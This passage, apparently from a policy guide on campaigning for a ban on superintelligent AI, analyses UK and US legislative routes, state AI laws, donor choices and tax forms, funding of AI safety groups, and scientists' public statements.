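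The next step is second reading, the first debate on what the bill would do. In the current session, private members' bills have priority on 13 Fridays from 4 September 2026 to 19 March 2027, according to an order of the House republished on the website Parallel Parliament (2026). Sobel's bill was scheduled for second reading on 13 November.

UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists Sobel's bill twelfth of 28 that day. Five of the eleven bills ahead of it belonged to one MP, the Conservative member for Christchurch, who had 13 on the list. The Commons spends five hours on these bills on a Friday and seldom gets through more than two or three contested ones, so Sobel's was almost certainly not debated.

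A bill that MPs don't reach can still pass second reading at the end of the day's sitting if nobody objects. But a single shout of "Object" stops it, and the government's whips, who manage its MPs, routinely object to bills that ministers dislike. The bill then moves to another Friday. Parallel Parliament's record for 11 July 2025 shows this happening to one bill after another. The Climate and Nature Bill moved to 29 May 2026, but the session ended before that date and the bill lapsed.

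Sobel's bill did not appear on the UK Parliament's list for 4 December, the last of these Fridays in 2026. Seven remain in 2027, but from 29 January bills that have already passed their early stages go first. If Sobel's bill is still waiting when the session ends, it will lapse.

In a typical session, about one in twenty private members' bills becomes law, nearly always with the government's support. Most of these come from a ballot at the start of the session, which gives 20 MPs first claim on the Fridays set aside for such bills. Parallel Parliament's *Commons PMBs currently before Parliament* listed 185 Commons bills in the summer of 2025 that had not got past introduction. A Ten Minute Rule bill, which doesn't come through the ballot, therefore has much worse odds than one in twenty.

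Supporters could improve their chances by entering the next ballot together. About 450 MPs usually enter, and the first seven names drawn can each expect a full debate. If 30 of the entrants were willing to take up a ban bill, the chance of at least one of them coming in the top seven would be about

1 − (420/450)⁷ = 0.38

Opponents could still talk until time ran out. To stop them, the sponsor needs at least 100 MPs to vote to end the debate, on a day when most MPs are in their constituencies. The September letter supporting Sobel's bill had more than 70 signatures from several parties, but some came from peers, who can't vote in the Commons. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) lists the former Labour shadow chancellor John McDonnell and the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith among them. Support from such different politicians helps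 with publicity, but the bill would need many more MPs to attend and vote.

In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel concedes that the bill may not produce an international agreement on its own, but he expects it to make the government "reckon with the threats on our doorstep".

### Debates, questions and inquiries

Peers raised superintelligence before MPs debated it in the main Commons chamber. On 8 January 2026 one peer urged the government to recognise an extinction threat, prevent superintelligence in Britain and champion an international ban, according to Parallel Parliament. On 29 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, opened a short debate on whether the government would propose an international moratorium. He thanked ControlAI for its support.

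Such a debate ends without a vote, but a minister has to answer it. In this case, the minister argued that Britain could best protect itself by becoming a world leader in developing and deploying AI (Hersey, 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*). Five days later, in reply to Baroness Berger, another minister told the Lords that some experts thought AI could exceed human abilities by 2030, according to Parallel Parliament. Campaigners can quote such an answer to other officials, though the minister was only reporting what some experts believe.

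Written questions are even quicker. On 5 October, Lord Nagaraju asked whether the Lords would try a regular question slot on AI, and he received an answer on 14 October. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the procedure committee had no plans for such a slot because peers could already use topical and urgent questions.

MPs debated AI safety in December 2025 in Westminster Hall, a side chamber of the Commons that cannot pass laws. The MP who opened the debate thanked two people from PauseAI for their help. Ben Lake of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru was to lead a debate on regulating advanced AI in the main chamber on 19 November 2026, in time set aside for backbenchers. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, calls it the chamber's first on the subject. There may have been an earlier one, because Mansfield (2026), in *Ben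 Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, had announced a debate by Lake for the evening of 26 October.

Lake planned to ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems and for Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek international cooperation. Backbench debates can end in a vote, but the result doesn't bind ministers.

Select committees can press an issue for longer than a debate can, because they can take evidence for months and then publish recommendations that the government has to answer. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, questioned Roman Yampolskiy about superintelligence. In September 2026 it called for a comprehensive AI bill and a new statutory oversight system because it thought existing law could not manage the risks, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human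 rights threats* (2026). The committee's call carries more weight than a campaign letter because members of several parties agreed on it after hearing witnesses. But a broad AI bill could cover discrimination, privacy and surveillance without addressing superintelligence.

### Amending a government bill

An amendment avoids the Friday queue because it attaches to a bill that already has government time. Sobel's proposed power to shut down data centres was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects computer networks that the country depends on. lgonza explains that the amendment, titled "Last-resort powers in respect of data centres and AI models", would have let a minister order a shutdown. It also defined superintelligence as AI systems that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upset international stability. This could have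 been the first legal definition of the term anywhere, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

The disadvantage is that an amendment has to fit the bill's subject. A clause on shutting down computers in an emergency fits a cyber security bill, but a permanent ban on a kind of research probably wouldn't.

After the Hugging Face attack, Sobel encouraged the Lords to take the amendment forward in the autumn. The Lords is a sensible choice because the government lacks a majority there and peers can debate every amendment tabled, whereas in the Commons the Speaker selects only a few. But MPs can remove any clause that peers add, so peers can usually get a concession at most. A minister may promise a review, or introduce a weaker version of the power, in return for the amendment's withdrawal.

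### Getting a bill through Congress

A new bill in Congress normally goes to a committee, whose chair decides whether to hold a hearing or a vote on it. Most bills get neither. Members had introduced about 16,000 bills since January 2025 by the time the Sanders–Casar bill was filed, judging by its numbers, H.R. 10538 and S. 5493. The previous Congress had a similar number of bills, and fewer than 300 became law.

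Co-sponsors show a chair how much support a bill has, but they can't make the chair act. In the House, 218 members can force a vote by signing a discharge petition, but this rarely works for a controversial bill. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) describes the bill's backers as progressives. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which has roughly 100 members, so even if they all signed, he would have less than half the signatures he needs. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Cappelletti wrote in September that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, where lawmakers had struggled to agree on much milder rules for AI.

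Hearings are easier to get than votes and can be useful in themselves. A committee can question executives under oath and demand internal documents, and the testimony and documents may help later investigators or regulators. In the House, the minority party can normally call some of its own witnesses, but the chair picks the subject.

This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill that hasn't passed by then lapses. Sponsors have to reintroduce their bills under new numbers and ask for co-sponsors again. The ban's sponsors should then find it easier to get hearings, because the Democrats won both houses in November and will choose the committee chairs. The sponsors will still need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate and, if Trump vetoes the bill, to override him.

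### Data centres and shutdown powers

Sanders's other bill, the data centre moratorium he proposed in March, has more obvious public support, as the local ballots showed. Inspectors could also easily check compliance, since nobody can hide the construction of a frontier data centre.

The moratorium's effect on frontier AI would be slower and less certain. Companies could keep training models in existing data centers and would lose only the additional computing power they had planned. They could also put newer chips in those buildings, unless the law forbade it, or build abroad. A campaign that supports a moratorium also has to decide what to do if Congress addresses electricity prices and water use but doesn't regulate the AI systems.

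Emergency shutdown bills have supporters in both American parties. In September the Republican senator John Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual debate and votes but fails if any senator objects. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that the request failed. The attempt took very little Senate time and put an objection on the public record, but it did not show how many senators would have voted for the bill.

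The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a separate House bill, will also lapse in January. Sponsors of such bills can sometimes attach them to legislation that Congress passes every year, such as the defence budget. Party leaders control most of what goes into that legislation, so a sponsor needs an ally among them or something to trade.

A shutdown power is easier for legislators to support than a ban, because companies can go on developing until something goes wrong.

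### What states can do

State legislators have got further than members of Congress. California's first serious attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers of very large models to be able to shut them down fully, and would have let the state sue over severe harm. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, then introduced SB 53, a narrower bill focused on disclosure, which Newsom signed a year after the veto.

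SB 53 applies in full to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. They have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They also have to give state officials summaries of the risks from models they use in-house, which a law limited to public releases would not cover. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

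New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that clause before signing the bill in December. The final law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, mostly requires disclosure. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours and face fines of up to $3 million for repeat offences.

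Neither California nor New York makes developers wait for permission, but both states' laws require a state office to receive the reports. California's law uses an existing office, and New York's creates a new one. Staff at these offices will learn to interpret the reports, and a licensing system would need people with that skill.

A state could try to go further and ban superintelligence within its borders. California would be the obvious place, since several frontier developers have their headquarters there. Companies would sue, arguing that one state was burdening trade across the country. A 2023 Supreme Court ruling gives states some defence, because it upheld a Californian law on the treatment of pigs even though the law mostly affected farmers in other states. But a company could avoid a ban on development by moving the work to another state. States have firmer control over land, electricity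 and tax breaks, which is why so many of them have started with data centres.

Congress can override state laws, a power called pre-emption, and the technology industry has pressed it to do so. The Senate voted 99–1 against a ban on state AI laws in July 2025, but supporters tried again that autumn, as the Future of Life Institute's *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025) describes. Congress left the ban out of that year's defence bill. Trump then signed an order in December telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and agencies to use some federal funding to pressure states.

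An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still has to win in court or persuade Congress. Congress will have Democratic majorities from January 2027, so pre-emption would most likely take the form of a trade in which states give up their powers in return for federal safety rules. Campaigners would have to judge whether the federal rules were worth that loss. A weak national law that cancelled SB 53 and the RAISE Act would leave them with less than they have now and prevent states from trying anything stronger.

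### Asking for everything or for something that could pass

Sobel, Sanders and Casar put the full demand into a bill. Their texts give supporters something definite to endorse and let lawyers find faults before anyone has to apply the law. If a serious accident changed opinion, legislators would already have a draft, which matters because laws written in a week after a disaster tend to be bad. A ban bill may also make licensing look moderate, although the experiments on radical groups found this effect for radical tactics, not radical demands.

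But it is also easy to refuse. The British government rejected Sobel's ban on the day he introduced it, but said it was exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). A month later, ministers still couldn't agree on how far AI rules should go or which risks they should cover (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). A campaigner with a workable draft law for a shutdown power or mandatory testing might influence that argument more than one who only argued for a ban.

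Groups that share the sponsors' fears can also decline to back their bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar but didn't endorse their ban. He used to run Republican campaigns, and anyone who hopes to win Republican votes has reason to be careful about a bill from two leading progressives. He had also already called for a deal with China, and their pause doesn't wait for one. Casar's idea of a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement responds to the problem of winning Republican votes. It would do less about competition with China, because American companies would still give up a way to speed up their research while Chinese companies kept it.

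Legislators may pass a narrow bill and consider the matter closed. California's experience is mildly encouraging, since politicians there kept working on AI oversight after Wiener's ambitious bill failed and the smaller one passed. In Britain, Friends of the Earth had its own climate bill presented to Parliament in 2005. That bill never became law, but after the letters and the 412 signatures, the government introduced the bill that became the Climate Change Act. Both cases suggest starting with the full demand and having a smaller bill ready for when a government wants to be seen to act. But these are the cases people remember, and many other ambitious bills must have led to nothing.

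The British government has so far responded through international diplomacy. The September letter asked Burnham to support Sobel's bill and to pursue an international agreement through the G20. His Manchester Compact uses the G20 but offers principles instead of a prohibition. He may well have chosen that course without the letter, since it suits a country that hosts few frontier developers and wants to lead a summit.

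International principles could help the ban's supporters if other governments later turn them into law. They also give ministers a reason to postpone a domestic bill until Britain sees what its partners accept. Sobel and Lake can test this by submitting a written question every few months asking when the government will publish a draft AI bill, which would at least make a postponement visible.

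## Donors: choosing what to fund and through which legal form

ControlAI used donations to draft Alex Sobel's bill and brief many of the politicians who support it. A donor who wants to fund more of this work should decide which activities to fund before choosing an organisation, because donations for research and public education get much better tax treatment than donations for lobbying.

### What the money can buy

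Advertising can use almost any amount of money. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour explain that ControlAI would spend about $16 million a year of that budget on advertisements, which they expect people to see between 700 million and 5.3 billion times. Spread evenly, that would be at least three views per American adult, but they think people need seven to ten to remember a message. They might therefore show the advertisements to a tenth of adults, about 30 times each.

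Lobbying costs less because there are only 535 members of Congress. The same budget would pay for about 18 staff to brief them, or one for every 30 members, and ControlAI thinks the staff could meet every member within six months.

Legal drafting is cheaper still and easy to neglect. A retired parliamentary drafter hired for a few weeks would probably have caught the wrong cross-references in ControlAI's UK draft. A donor could also pay for the drafting of a bill that nobody has written yet, such as Greg Casar's "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement.

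Verification research develops ways to check that companies and countries comply with limits on AI development. It suits donors who are unsure about a ban, because a treaty, a pause and a licensing system would all need it, though results may take years.

Whistleblowers need a lawyer before they speak, often within days, so the money has to be in place already. A few hours of advice are cheap, but a retaliation lawsuit can last years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The donor should let the lawyers choose the cases and should never offer to pay for confidential documents.

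### American legal forms

Most American non-profits that work on AI are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts, which from 2026 saves someone in the top federal bracket up to 35 cents per dollar. A charity may publish research and educate the public freely, but it may lobby only within limits and may not support or oppose candidates.

By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of what a charity does, and the statute doesn't define substantial. A charity can avoid this uncertainty by filing a short form to come under section 501(h), which sets the limit by formula. The charity may spend on lobbying 20 per cent of the first $500,000 of its yearly spending on its charitable work, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of the rest, up to $1 million. For a charity that spends $1.5 million a year, the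 limit is

(0.20 × 500,000) + (0.15 × 500,000) + (0.10 × 500,000) = $225,000

At most a quarter of that, $56,250, may pay for appeals that urge the public to contact legislators about a proposed law. A charity that exceeds either limit pays a 25 per cent tax on the excess. If its spending averages more than one and a half times the limit over four years, it loses its tax exemption.

These limits are looser than they seem. Legally, a charity is lobbying only when it takes a side on a specific bill or legislative proposal, so explaining to a senator why superintelligence might be dangerous doesn't count. A charity that sends 60 unpaid volunteers to Congress has to count only its staff time and expenses. It may also campaign in a referendum on data centres, because the tax code treats the voters as the legislature.

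Few charities in this field are likely to reach the lobbying limit. The Future of Life Institute spent $17.4 million in 2024, which would give it the maximum limit of $1 million, but Longterm Wiki, an online reference work about the field, lists only $360,000 of lobbying.

A social welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit for its cause. It may also support candidates as long as that isn't its main activity, and it doesn't have to publish its donors' names. But donors can't deduct their gifts. ControlAI uses this form in the United States. Miotti and colleagues invite individuals to get in touch about gifts of $100,000 or more and say ControlAI isn't set up to receive smaller ones.

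A donor in the top tax bracket who is willing to give up $65,000 after tax can make a deductible gift of $100,000 to a charity or a non-deductible gift of $65,000 to a social welfare organisation. If the charity spends $1.5 million a year and uses its whole lobbying allowance, about $15,000 of the gift goes on lobbying, while the social welfare organisation can spend all $65,000 on it. The deduction is therefore a good reason to choose a charity for funding research, but a poor one for changing a law.

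A private foundation is a 501(c)(3) organisation that usually gets its money from one person, family or company. It has to pay out roughly 5 per cent of its assets each year. It owes a 20 per cent tax on every dollar it spends on lobbying, so in practice foundations don't lobby. They can still give general support to a public charity that lobbies, as long as they don't earmark the money for that purpose.

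Many individuals instead use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that gives them a tax deduction immediately and pays out grants later on their advice. Most of these funds pay only charities. In the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a donor with most of their giving money in such a fund considered PauseAI US because it is a 501(c)(3). Donors who want to affect elections directly can give to a super PAC.

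### British charities

A British charity may campaign for a new law if the law would further its charitable purpose, but campaigning can't be all it ever does. It must not support a party or candidate. Courts have long held that an organisation set up to change the law can't be a charity. A charity that promotes public safety could therefore call for a ban on superintelligence, but an organisation founded to obtain the ban couldn't register as a charity.

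ControlAI is a non-profit in Britain but not a charity, so donations to it don't qualify for Gift Aid, a tax relief that lets charities claim 25p from the government for each £1 a taxpayer gives. Britain has no equivalent of the 501(h) formula, so a charity's trustees must judge how much campaigning is reasonable and be able to defend their decision to the Charity Commission. In the year before a general election, any group that spends more than £10,000 on campaigning that voters could reasonably see as an attempt to influence them must register with the Electoral Commission.

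### Who pays for the campaign now

A few people who made fortunes in technology provide most of the philanthropic money for AI safety. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gives away the money of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders* puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $336 million since 2014, including about $50 million in 2024. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has given more than $150 million, mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributed $34.3 million in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute $665.8 million in 2021.

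Most of this money has gone to research and policy work, and the groups that campaign for a pause have very little of it.

| Organisation | Legal form | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 501(c)(3) | Revenue of $21.3 million and spending of $17.4 million in 2024 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 501(c)(3) | Spending of about $7 million a year |
| PauseAI (global) | Dutch non-profit | Less than $600,000 in total since 2023 |
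| PauseAI US | 501(c)(3) | About $440,000 projected for 2026 |
| ControlAI | 501(c)(4) in the US, non-profit in the UK | 9 to 15 staff in 2025 and early 2026; seeks $50 million a year |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has studied the dangers of superintelligence for over two decades and now mainly tries to persuade the public and governments to stop its development. In late 2025 it ran its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million.

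PauseAI's finances are far more precarious. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes wrote in mid-2026 that the global organisation would run out of money in October. It needed $300,000 a year to survive. With $1 million, it would hire more organisers and a fundraising director, and with $3.5 million it would run its first paid campaigns. The British group had guaranteed funding only until the end of June, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. Less than three months later, tens of thousands of people joined its campaign. If the group had closed in the summer, it couldn't have signed them up, which is a good argument for paying an organisation's running costs in quiet periods.

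### Why large funders hold back

Coefficient Giving has not announced a rule against funding pause campaigns. *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, one donor's review of possible grantees, found no approach to extinction risk that Coefficient Giving had explicitly ruled out. The funder had also backed Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI behaviour to policymakers and the public. But neither PauseAI nor ControlAI has announced a grant from Coefficient Giving, and PauseAI's total spending since 2023 is about 1 per cent of what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2024 alone.

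Funders rarely explain why they turn an applicant down, so any account of their reasons is partly guesswork. Da Rui and Fournes reply to the objections they consider strongest: that public opinion has little influence on a decision like this, that nobody can build a big enough movement in time, that governments will never agree to a pause, and that the movement will turn into general hostility to AI. There is some evidence for the last objection. In the discussion of their post, a PauseAI Australia director estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints.

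Another participant relayed a subtler worry that more skilled political operators could capture the campaign. In the Progressive Era, a commission meant to protect the public from American railways may have ended up helping the railways suppress competition. AI companies might likewise set up a joint safety body, gain influence over whose research may go ahead, and continue their own. The participant still favoured a global stop, but the example suggests that donors should fund people who can scrutinise the details of a bill as well as people who demand one.

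*Where I Am Donating in 2025* favors funding pause advocacy. It calls a global ban "a bad plan" but supports it as better than the alternatives. It admits to having no strong argument for this ranking, and a funder who believes that technical research can make AI safe will rank the options differently.

### Judging a grantee: the ControlAI evaluation

In 2026, lgonza and a co-author published the most detailed evaluation of any of these campaigns, covering ControlAI's work with British lawmakers. They compared that campaign with eight other British campaigns that sought pledges or signatures, and estimated how many staff in each worked directly on lawmakers. The table gives their estimates for five campaigns, and its last column shows yearly recruits per staff member.

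| Campaign | Lawmakers recruited | Per year | Staff working on lawmakers | Per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 in 16 months | 94 | about 3 | 31 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 in 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 in 12 months | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | about 50 in 3 years | 17 | 0.5–2 | 8–33 |
| The Big Ask (climate act) | 412 in 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |

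lgonza concludes that direct briefings won more lawmakers per member of staff than the other campaigns' methods did. That may be right, but if Zero Hour had only one person on the job, it did better. ControlAI's total also includes 32 members of the devolved legislatures, while all of Zero Hour's 246 sat at Westminster. Counting only Westminster, ControlAI recruited about 23 per staff member per year, which is near the bottom of Zero Hour's range.

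But ControlAI had a harder task than Zero Hour or the Big Ask. It started with no contacts in Parliament, whereas Zero Hour had more than 75,000 registered supporters and began after Parliament had already passed the Climate Change Act. The Big Ask asked MPs to sign a motion, as they do many times a year, which is less risky for a politician than signing a statement about human extinction.

The evaluators have close ties to ControlAI: some ControlAI staff founded Torchbearer Community, and ControlAI could comment on the draft. To make up for this, the evaluators published their work openly and invited criticism. They recommend ControlAI as one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk, but their evidence doesn't support this because they compared it with other lobbying campaigns, not with verification research or technical safety work.

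lgonza counts staff rather than money, so the cost of each signature depends on what an adviser costs. Suppose that it is £100,000 a year, including taxes and office space. Three advisers for 16 months would then cost

3 × (16 ÷ 12) × £100,000 = £400,000

or £3,200 for each of the 125 signatories. If half of them would have signed anyway, the money won only 62.5 signatures, at £6,400 each. Counting a whole organisation of 12 people at the same rate gives £12,800 per signatory, or £25,600 if half would have signed anyway. The higher pair is too high for the British work alone, because some of those 12 worked on the media and on other countries. The lower pair leaves out the managers and publicity that helped the advisers.

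Even £25,600 would be cheap for a signature that helped to pass a law. But no such law had passed by December 2026.

Forecasts of final success are harder to judge. Miotti and colleagues give ControlAI about a 10 per cent chance of obtaining an international ban with a budget of $50 million a year, and about 30 per cent with $500 million. On these figures, each percentage point costs $5 million a year for the first $50 million and $22.5 million a year beyond that. They admit that the probabilities come mostly from gut feeling.

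They also list six conditions for success. If these were independent and equally likely, each would need about a 68 per cent chance for the chance of meeting all six to reach 10 per cent (0.68⁶ ≈ 0.10). One condition is that superintelligence becomes a top-ten issue in the United States and two or three other large countries. AI as a whole ranked only 29th in the Blue Rose poll. Another is that the United States and China join the ban, or that a coalition is strong enough to deter countries that don't join.

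A donor can ask an applicant for forecasts that can be checked within a year, such as how many members of Congress will have publicly called for a ban, and then compare them with what happened. The applicant should also provide accounts, say how many months its money will last and name some officials it has briefed. The donor can also ask how many of the applicant's political supporters belong to one party, because a single election can remove many of them. The Conservative Environment Network, one of the campaigns in lgonza's comparison, had the support of more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election.

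Donors should also check whether they are giving to PauseAI or PauseAI US. Prospective donors disagreed sharply online over how the head of PauseAI US treats other people in the field.

### Donations and access to Congress

Donors to candidates may get meetings with officials that other people don't. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested this in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had given to political campaigns. Randomly chosen offices were told that the visitors were donors, while the rest were told only that they were constituents.

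The member of Congress or the chief of staff joined the meeting in 12.5 per cent of the offices that knew about the donations and 2.4 per cent of the others, but those figures represent only about eight offices and three offices. Using a broader definition of senior officials, the researchers found that donors got access three to four times as often as constituents did.

The experiment didn't measure whether any member changed a vote. It also concerned people who give to candidates, so a gift to MIRI or a foundation grant to ControlAI wouldn't get a donor the same access. A wealthy supporter of a ban could legally give to a representative's campaign and later ask for a meeting, but must never tie the donation to a vote. Most offices in both groups sent only junior staff or held no meeting, which is some comfort to supporters without money.

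### Dependence on one donor

The Future of Life Institute had revenue of $482,479 in 2020 and $549.5 million in 2021, the year of Buterin's gift, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*. In 2022 other donors gave it just $21,898, judging by accounts it filed with the German parliament's lobbying register. The institute's *Finances* describes the gift as unconditional and says part of it serves as an endowment, so the institute, unlike most grantees, is protected if Buterin changes his mind.

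Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had promised large sums to AI safety groups when the exchange collapsed in November 2022. The grants stopped, and the bankruptcy administrators asked some groups to return money they had already received.

American tax law gives charities a further reason to find many donors. To remain a public charity, an organisation normally needs at least a third of its support over five years to come from the public, and each donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2 per cent of the total. If a charity raises $4 million from one person and $1 million from small donors, only $100,000 of the large gift counts, so its public support is $1.1 million out of $5 million, or 22 per cent. It may still qualify by showing that it actively seeks wider support. If it fails, it becomes a private foundation and effectively loses the right to lobby.

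### Stakes in AI companies and the charge that the movement is bought

Some of the main funders of AI safety have also invested in AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz was also an early investor. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that Tallinn is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies on safety, and that an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board. SaferAI has downgraded companies, so its ratings don't seem uniformly favorable, but it publishes no conflict-of-interest policy.

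A strict pause would probably cost Anthropic's shareholders money, so self-interest is a poor explanation when a shareholder funds a campaign for a pause. Self-interest better explains gifts to groups that want rules Anthropic could easily meet. In either case, a grantee can publish the names of its large donors and the companies they have invested in, and can keep donors out of decisions about those companies.

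David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued in November 2025 that donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI, according to Fortune (2025). He cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a moratorium. She traces much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, who she says put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing extinction risk from AI.

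The money does come from very few people, but most of it didn't pay for campaigning. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, claimed in a report that a network centred on Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion. By Longterm Wiki's count, only about 8 per cent of Coefficient Giving's grants since 2014 went to AI safety. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the New York Post's use of the report deceptive. The Post also quoted the head of Build American AI, which does not disclose its own donors.

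Opponents of restrictions also have plenty of money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, their executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms. That total includes money Anthropic gave to support stronger safeguards.

At least some of the public's distrust of AI arose without donors' money, since Gallup found large majorities in favour of safety rules in 2025, when PauseAI had a few hundred thousand dollars a year. But a legislator who suspects that a rich donor paid for letters about AI will discount them. A donor can reduce that suspicion by giving openly and by paying for organisers and training rather than mass-produced messages.

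### When to stop

A donor can stop funding a campaign more easily if they and the grantee agree on the conditions before the first payment. For a campaign in Parliament, they might expect signatures in the first year, a committee recommendation or an amendment in the second, and a government bill in the third. The Big Ask got a climate bill into the government's programme 18 months after its launch. By December 2026, ControlAI had been lobbying for two years, and the government had not announced a bill on superintelligence. ControlAI's issue was much newer to Parliament, so a donor could reasonably allow it more time, but should decide how much.

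A grantee may also stop needing the money. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* judged the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety to be good organisations that weren't short of funds. Other grantees may drift from their purpose, for instance by campaigning mainly against data centres because that attracts more members. A donor who decides to stop funding a group should give at least six months' notice, because a small group that loses its main grant without warning will lose its staff and their contacts with legislators.

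## Scientists: statements, testimony and refusing work

Scientists outside the AI companies can sign or organise a public statement, advise legislators, or decline work and persuade colleagues to do the same. Legislators discount what campaigners paid by donors tell them about science. These scientists are harder to dismiss, because they know the subject and most would gain nothing from a ban.

### Five public statements

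In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months (*What open letters have been written about AI safety?*). The signers included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Elon Musk, who had registered his own AI company, xAI, that month.

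Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and hundreds of prominent people signed it, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio for work on neural networks, signed this statement but not the pause letter. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and four leaders of Anthropic, including Dario Amodei, also signed the statement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025).

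| Statement | What it asked for | Signatures | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A halt of at least six months to training above GPT-4's level | Over 30,000 | Companies kept training |
| Extinction-risk sentence, May 2023 | Priority for the risk, but no particular action | Hundreds of prominent people | Britain hosted the first AI safety summit that November |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | An international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | 300+ prominent people, 90+ organisations | No agreement by 5 December 2026 |
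| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support | 71,390 by July 2026 | Ban bills in the US and UK in September 2026 |
| MisAnthropic Statement, November 2026 | Rejection of Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power" | Over 1,000 in six days | Anthropic's record share sale went ahead |

Nobody has shown that any of these statements caused what followed. The signature counts aren't comparable. Anyone could sign the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, and its total includes 5,000 names from a separate petition. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is open only to people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement", and its organisers review each signatory.

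### What a precise demand gains and loses

The pause letter named an action, a threshold and a length of time, so the heads of the companies that would have had to stop work did not sign it. But those terms also let anyone see, six months later, that no leading developer had complied. The extinction-risk sentence has no such terms, so nobody can be shown to have violated it. Amodei could sign it in 2023 and reject a pause in 2026 without contradicting himself.

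The Red Lines organisers set a precise date but endorse no specific red line, leaving that choice to scientists and diplomats. This allowed OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, to sign alongside PauseAI, the Chinese developer Z.ai and several leading Chinese academics. But a government could claim to have met the demand with a rule that nobody opposes. One of the organisers' examples is a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, which they say the United States and China have already agreed on.

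Senior UN officials have since taken up the idea. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for international red lines in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). On 24 November the UN secretary-general asked for safeguards "within a year", according to the headline of Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). His deadline would fall almost a year after the Red Lines deadline.

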